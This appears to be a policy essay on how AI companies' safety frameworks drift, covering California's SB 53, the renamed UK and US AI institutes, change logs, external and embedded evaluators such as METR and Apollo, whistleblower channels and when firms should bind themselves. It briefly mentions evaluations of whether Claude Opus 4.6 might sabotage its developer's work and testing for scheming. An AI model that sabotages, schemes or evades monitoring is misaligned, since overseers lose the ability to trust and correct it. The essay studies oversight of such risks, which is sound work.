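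A capability test can only measure a model that already exists, and Anthropic's trouble with its biological tests shows how long people can argue about the result. SB 53 requires the department to consider how early, simply and verifiably a company can determine whether the law covers it. These are nearly the same reasons Heim and Koessler give for using compute, so the department will probably keep it as a criterion in some form.

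It is still unclear whether California's 10²⁶ threshold has hardened. A threshold that misses some models is tolerable if regulators have a second way to catch them. In the EU, the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ as posing systemic risk, and can change the number without a new act of parliament. A company above the threshold can also argue that its model doesn't pose such a risk. California has no power to add a model below its threshold. Its second test, revenue, can only exempt companies from requirements. A developer with a model above the threshold but modest sales must publish basic information and report incidents, but doesn't need a framework. The department must complete its first review by 1 January 2027, and it can only make recommendations. The threshold will have hardened if the department finds that it no longer works and the legislature leaves it unchanged.

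### The institutes change their names

Britain and the United States both announced an AI safety institute in November 2023, around the summit at Bletchley Park. The institutes would test advanced models, usually with the developer's permission, and build expertise that governments lacked, but neither was a regulator. Both changed their names in 2025, after elections brought in new governments.

| | Britain | United States |
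|---|---|---|
| Original name | AI Safety Institute | US AI Safety Institute |
| Early aim | To "minimise surprise" from rapid advances in AI, including harm to society | To develop the science, tests and guidance for safe AI |
| New name | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) |
| Work it kept | Tests for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | Voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks |
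| Work it gained | Criminal misuse, with the Home Office | Assessing foreign AI systems and resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation |
| Money | £100 million for the taskforce it grew from; later about £66 million a year | $10 million from Congress for 2024, and about the same for 2026 |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | A few dozen at most |

In Britain, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also said that its work "won't change", which can't be entirely right, because the founding document had included effects on society. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. This is mostly accurate, since the institute had always put much of its effort into severe risks. In July 2025 it also launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with £15 million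 for research on keeping AI systems under control, which the everyday meaning of "security" would hardly cover. Britain narrowed the institute's focus but kept most of its original purpose, though someone who valued its work on bias could reasonably call the change a dilution.

The American change went deeper. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". He misdescribed the institute, whose guidance was voluntary, but his statement showed that the new government wanted to help American companies compete and to test models mainly for threats to national security.

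Mahoney and Thelen's idea of conversion fits this case better than mutation, since a new administration took over a working organisation and gave it another job. Mutation is the wrong word because the government discarded the term and kept much of the work. Lutnick published the new aims under his own name. Unlike an employee who reinterprets a policy without telling anyone, an elected government is also entitled to replace its predecessor's purposes.

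Judging by the budgets, the American institute's change of name may matter less than the decisions made at its founding. Even when "safety" was still in its name, it had about an eighth of its British counterpart's money, although nearly all the leading developers were American. Its testers also remained useful to a government with different priorities. In September 2025 the renamed centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported that they performed worse than American models and were much easier to hijack. An official could have commissioned that study out of concern about catastrophic misuse or to help sell American software.

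## What can keep a framework close to its purpose?

When Howard Lutnick changed the American institute's aims in 2025, he published the new ones, so anyone could compare them with the old. Drift inside a company is usually harder to see. It also has several causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. For example, a redline shows where wording has been weakened, but not where staff have stopped following wording that hasn't changed.

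### Write down what each rule is for

A rule becomes hard to change when people forget the reason for it. Staff at Alder, the invented AI company, kept giving the outside biologists two weeks with each model, although two weeks had only been a guess at the time needed for models that answered questions. Alder could have noted this beside the rule, along with what would justify changing it.

Anthropic often gives such reasons when it changes a rule. In May 2025, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, it narrowed the security half of the standard so that it no longer covered any sophisticated insiders. Previously, only those working for a hostile state had been left out. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak is more likely than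 theft to make this possible. But one employee who leaked the weights could also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, so the argument depends on how unlikely such a leak is.

A reason that first appears when a company changes a rule is weaker evidence than one written beside the original rule, because the company may have looked for it after deciding on the change. A recorded purpose is useless if it is so vague that any rule would satisfy it. Nitze's group copied the objectives of NSC 20/4 into NSC-68 word for word and built a far larger programme on them. "Keep catastrophic risk low" would give a company the same freedom to change its rules. Testers could check a more specific purpose, such as "no novice should get usable help with a biological weapon".

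### List every change

Redlines deal with silent dilution. To find out how much they add to written summaries, Zhu traced one small revision in full, from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy. The revision involved 61 commitments and five material changes. The redline marked all five changes, while Anthropic's two written summaries left two unidentified.

In Zhu's wider sample, companies that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified (a rank correlation of −0.58). The length of the explanation correlated more weakly (−0.24). Eight revisions are too few to draw firm conclusions, but short lists can easily leave changes out, as when Microsoft published six items to cover 21 material changes.

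Zhu therefore proposes requiring companies to list each material change to a commitment and state whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form that readers can check against the text. Alder, for example, would need only one line to report that it weakened a commitment by changing "will examine" to "will seek to examine, where practicable". The Californian and European rules call for explanations, but companies can give these without identifying individual changes. Zhu found no sign that silent changes became rarer after California's law took effect, though there were only three revisions before that date and five after it. Europe would need few new procedures to add this requirement, because companies that sign its code already send each update to the AI Office within five business days.

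Zhu would let a redline satisfy the duty. That seems too lenient, because the redline for version 3.1 did not show the direction of two of the five changes. A company could also hide a serious change among hundreds of punctuation edits, and after a complete rewrite like version 3.0, nearly the whole document would be marked. A separate list of material changes avoids this, but the company still decides what counts as material unless a regulator defines it.

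Even with a perfect list, people can only see that a commitment has become weaker. Somebody then has to object, and the company has to care about the objection. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even though its critics could see it doing so.

### Keep the old goals where people can find them

People inside and outside a company forget what it used to promise. Anthropic keeps a public archive of the Frontier Safety Roadmap goals it has completed or substantially modified, with their original wording and target dates.

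Comparing a later report with a goal's original wording can reveal differences. Anthropic's goal of matching its bug bounty participants named filters for both chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison it reported in October used bounties on its biological weapons filters. There may be a good reason for the difference, but few readers would know to ask about it without the archive.

Anthropic has a similar rule for its practices. If a Risk Report describes a safeguard, the company must keep to that description or report noteworthy departures from it, usually in the next report. Few other provisions in any framework cover changes in practice when the text stays the same. The company decides what is noteworthy, so the rule will probably catch large, deliberate changes better than the gradual kind that Vaughan found at NASA.

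A company can also take its archive down, as Anthropic did with the earlier texts of its compliance framework. Zhu had to recover fourteen files from the Internet Archive and could not retrieve three known versions. Outsiders should therefore keep their own copies, which costs almost nothing. Zhu has published the whole collection with a digital fingerprint for each file, so anyone can tell whether a copy has changed.

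### Scheduled reviews and expiry dates

A scheduled review makes someone responsible for checking whether a rule still works, as the committee on recombinant DNA did. It mainly helps with rules that have become rigid or are outdated because circumstances have changed.

Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024 and admitted several lapses. It had finished its latest evaluations three days late. Some testers had not used basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability, and in one domain nobody had designed the tests to establish the required sixfold safety margin. Anthropic thought these lapses posed minimal risk. It concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance, then doubled the interval between evaluations to six months and dropped the numerical margin.

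Anthropic explained that the three-month deadline had led to rushed testing, and that nobody could yet calculate the right margin. Those are decent reasons, but people who review a requirement they missed can easily conclude that the requirement was at fault. Anthropic's current policy adds an outside review roughly once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether they worked.

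An expiry date goes further, because the rule disappears unless someone argues for keeping it. That suits a procedure like Alder's two-week exam, but it is a bad way to handle an expensive safeguard, since its opponents only have to wait for it to lapse. A company can get some of the benefit with less danger by letting the number expire and keeping the duty. If nobody at Alder had renewed or replaced the two-week period by a certain date, the company would have to hold its next model until someone did.

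### Project Solarium

President Eisenhower ordered a much more ambitious review of containment in 1953. Lettow writes in *U.S. National Security Strategy* that the new president was exasperated by how Truman's government had swung from drastic military cuts to a surge in spending. Eisenhower wanted a strategy the country could keep up for decades.

In an exercise called Project Solarium, President Eisenhower assembled three teams of experts from inside and outside the government and told each to make the case for a different approach.

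- Team A refined the existing strategy. The United States would keep enough forces to protect itself and help defend "vital areas" of the free world, strengthen its allies, exploit Soviet weaknesses by political and economic means, and wait for Soviet power to decline.
- Team B would draw a line around the territory the Soviet Union and its satellites controlled, and treat any advance across it as a cause for war.
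- Team C would do more to disrupt and weaken the Soviet bloc, and accept greater risks in doing so.

Kennan, who had lost the argument over NSC-68 three years earlier, led Team A. Eisenhower had brought him back and given him a fair chance to argue again. A company could do the same by inviting back a researcher who had resigned over its framework.

Eisenhower and his senior officials heard the three presentations together and debated them in later meetings. A planning board then combined the parts they thought best into a single strategy, NSC 162/2, which Eisenhower approved in October. During the debates the Treasury secretary, George Humphrey, gave up his demand for very tight limits on security spending and accepted a fairly high level that the country could sustain. The council also largely rejected using military force or open subversion to free countries already under communist control,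 judging both dangerous and unnecessary.

So the review replaced NSC-68's rush to prepare for a year of greatest danger with a steady effort, and it ruled out the most aggressive ways of pushing Soviet power back. It did not question whether to contain the Soviet Union, and it did not return the armed forces to the size Kennan had once thought sufficient, as the 1955 defence budget shows.

Lettow thinks it possible, "perhaps even likely", that Eisenhower ended up with the strategy he had wanted from the start. If so, the teams may have improved the policy, but they did not choose it. They forced him to hear the alternatives from people who believed in them, and the officials who had to carry out the strategy understood why he had rejected the others. He also told council members to advise him as individuals and not to settle for "merely a compromise of departmental positions". By contrast,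 Acheson had won approval for NSC-68 by collecting signatures from officials who agreed on the text but had never discussed the cost.

The process took a lot of time. The National Security Council met about once a week and spent much of its first year on planning. The process also depended on a president who liked planning. Eisenhower's council kept re-examining its strategy for the rest of his two terms, but Kennedy's advisers dismantled the system. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later admitted that they had been slow to develop adequate procedures of their own. If a company's reviews depend on its chief executive's habits, they could also end when that person leaves.

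### Outside reviewers

Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that Anthropic's Risk Reports would be worth much, but then changed his mind. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he found that the company had revealed a lot it didn't have to, some of it alarming. His new view depended on Anthropic not having left out the worst of it, which an outside reviewer can check by seeing the private version but readers of the public version can't.

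In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research substantially but had not yet doubled its pace. Doubling is part of the company's threshold for automated research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

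This could happen without anyone lying, since 1.97 is less than 2. But the public version left out the uncertainty, which was the most important thing to know about a number so close to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

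Anthropic needs a full external review only if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, or if its Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. A company that is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold can therefore avoid the main check on its judgment by concluding that it hasn't. To its credit, Anthropic brought in METR anyway, but the rule needs a different trigger. One option is to require a review whenever the company's own range of estimates includes the threshold.

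Reviewers can also get a report changed. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the second. METR's (2026) May review of the February Risk Report followed the same pattern.

The terms of these early reviews were weak. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to redact their review or stop its publication. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Still, a reviewer who knows a company can suppress a review may soften it without being asked.

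### Evaluators inside the company

A reviewer who sees only the company's report depends on what the company noticed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that a test of the finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The company's procedures may also be dangerous, for example if its monitoring doesn't cover every use of a model. Apollo, which tests models for signs of scheming, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the work itself, but an evaluator working inside OpenAI might have found the missing monitoring there.

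In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR evaluators this kind of access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto what they publish. Three weeks later, METR published the first results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR stated its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose how far its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

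This is a reasonable compromise, but readers now have to trust METR where they used to have to trust Anthropic. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that they should not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated someone at a firm would generally not be allowed to audit it. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank cannot remove those supervisors.

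Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. Anthropic's policy also bars people from reviewing its Risk Reports if they are related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone at the company, though it doesn't mention friends. The point about authority still stands, because METR can tell the public that something is wrong but can't stop a training run, and Anthropic can end the arrangement.

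Payment is another weak point. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence, including holding no shares in the company it evaluates, as one of an evaluator's requirements. If several developers paid into a common fund and someone else chose the evaluators, a strict evaluator would not have to worry about losing its next contract.

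OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but thought the terms fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo, one of the four, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

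That last provision is clever because it shows when something has been left unsaid. But a frightened employee will probably say less to an evaluator whose notes must go to management for confirmation. METR is also one of OpenAI's four groups, so the same small organisation now assesses two of the leading developers. It can usefully compare them, but a blind spot at METR would affect both assessments.

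### Compliance officers and protected reporting

Employees are often the first to know that practice has moved away from policy. The crews who flew the Nimrod could have corrected its safety case if anyone had shown it to them. Under Anthropic's policy, staff can report suspected breaches, anonymously if they like, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people raising safety concerns in public. In early 2026 it added a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

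The Responsible Scaling Officer is one of the people who can receive these reports. The same officer proposes changes to the policy, approves training and release decisions, and interprets unclear wording. An officer who badly wanted a release could therefore interpret a rule generously and then investigate the complaint about it. Anthropic has partly guarded against this. Staff can go to an executive who does not answer to the officer, a board member must receive any complaint about the officer, and the board gets an update every quarter.

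Outsiders can't tell how well any of this works, because the results go to the board. Anthropic doesn't have to tell the public even when it confirms a breach that poses a material safety risk. Written protections for speaking up also do little if staff don't trust them. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed thought their former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

Better protection would still leave another gap, because the reporting system covers only breaches of the policy. If the company follows a policy that has become too weak, employees have nothing to report. For example, once a company turns a commitment into a goal, employees can no longer report a failure to meet it as a breach.

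### Money and staff

A commitment without a budget is easy to neglect. Anthropic's policy makes the Responsible Scaling Officer oversee the "allocation of sufficient resources", but gives no figure. Stating a cost when the company adopts a commitment would show whether its leaders are prepared to pay. The figure might also lead them to reject the commitment, as Nitze feared when he left his $50 billion estimate out of NSC-68, but a company that won't pay for a safeguard in a quiet year is unlikely to do so when it is racing competitors.

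A published figure is not enough by itself. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received close to that share. Nobody outside the company could have checked how much computing power the team was getting while it existed.

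Linking safety spending to the scale of the work is probably more effective than promising a fixed amount. The cost of OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, rises with the computing it covers, so managers can't expand the work without paying for more monitoring. A quota for safety staff is easier to evade, because a company can meet it by giving existing employees new titles.

### How tightly should a company bind itself?

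These remedies mostly make drift easier to notice. A company could also make it harder to change a commitment at all, but then it might have to keep a bad one. A simple model shows what the choice depends on. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Binding pays if

q × t × B > (1 − q) × C

Here q is the chance that the rule will prove right, and t is the chance that leaders would abandon it if they were not bound to it. B is the benefit of keeping a right rule, and C is the harm of being held to a wrong one. The left side includes t because binding achieves nothing if the leaders would have kept the rule anyway.

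| | q | t | B | C | q × t × B | (1 − q) × C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule probably right | 0.7 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Bind |
| Rule probably wrong | 0.3 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Stay flexible |
| Probably right, but keeping it achieves little | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | Stay flexible |
| Probably wrong, but leaders are very likely to drop it | 0.4 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 | 3.6 | 3.0 | Bind |

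With the values in the first two rows, the two sides are equal when q is 0.5.

Karnofsky and his critics disagree about B and C as well as q. He thinks q was low for Anthropic's old rules because the company wrote them before anyone knew how ambiguous the tests would be or whether the safeguards were achievable. He also thinks B is small, because rivals would carry on during a pause, and C is large, because Anthropic would lose influence and its staff would face strong pressure to find their models harmless. The third row resembles his argument about B and C. Someone who accepts that argument will reject a binding promise to pause even if the rule is probably right.

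The critics emphasize t most. They expect a company to abandon a burdensome promise just when it starts to matter, so they see little value in a promise the company can drop at will. They also think B is larger, because a company that made large sacrifices to keep its word might persuade governments and rivals to take the danger seriously. Their argument, like the one in the fourth row, can succeed even if the old thresholds were badly drawn.

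Evidence could narrow some of this disagreement. Anthropic abandoned its promise, which suggests that t was high for that rule. But Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that in November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. No rule appears to have forced it to, so leaders will evidently make some sacrifices without being bound. Nobody has good evidence about B, because no company has kept a promise to pause alone for long enough to see how the others react.

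The model also undervalues binding in one respect, because it assumes that a company free to drop a wrong rule always would. Organisations often keep bad rules out of habit or fear of criticism. Karnofsky's complaint about the "sacred cow" is an example. If a free company would keep a wrong rule half the time anyway, binding adds only half of C and becomes worthwhile once q exceeds a third instead of a half.

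A company can bind itself to some parts of its framework and not others. The case for binding is strong for a rule to publish every version and list every change, because the rule is very likely to remain a good idea and would do little harm if it didn't. The case is weak for a particular test or a sixfold margin that nobody can calculate. The promise to pause is a difficult case because the benefit of binding if the promise remains right, and the harm if it doesn't, may both be very large.

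A notice period for weakening a policy would be a compromise. Anthropic's board can now approve a weaker policy that takes effect on the day the company publishes it. If any weakening instead took effect only after 90 days, and never applied to a model already in testing, leaders could still correct bad rules but could no longer weaken the policy to release a particular model. The notice period would also have to apply to changes to the notice rule itself, or a company in a hurry could delete that rule first.
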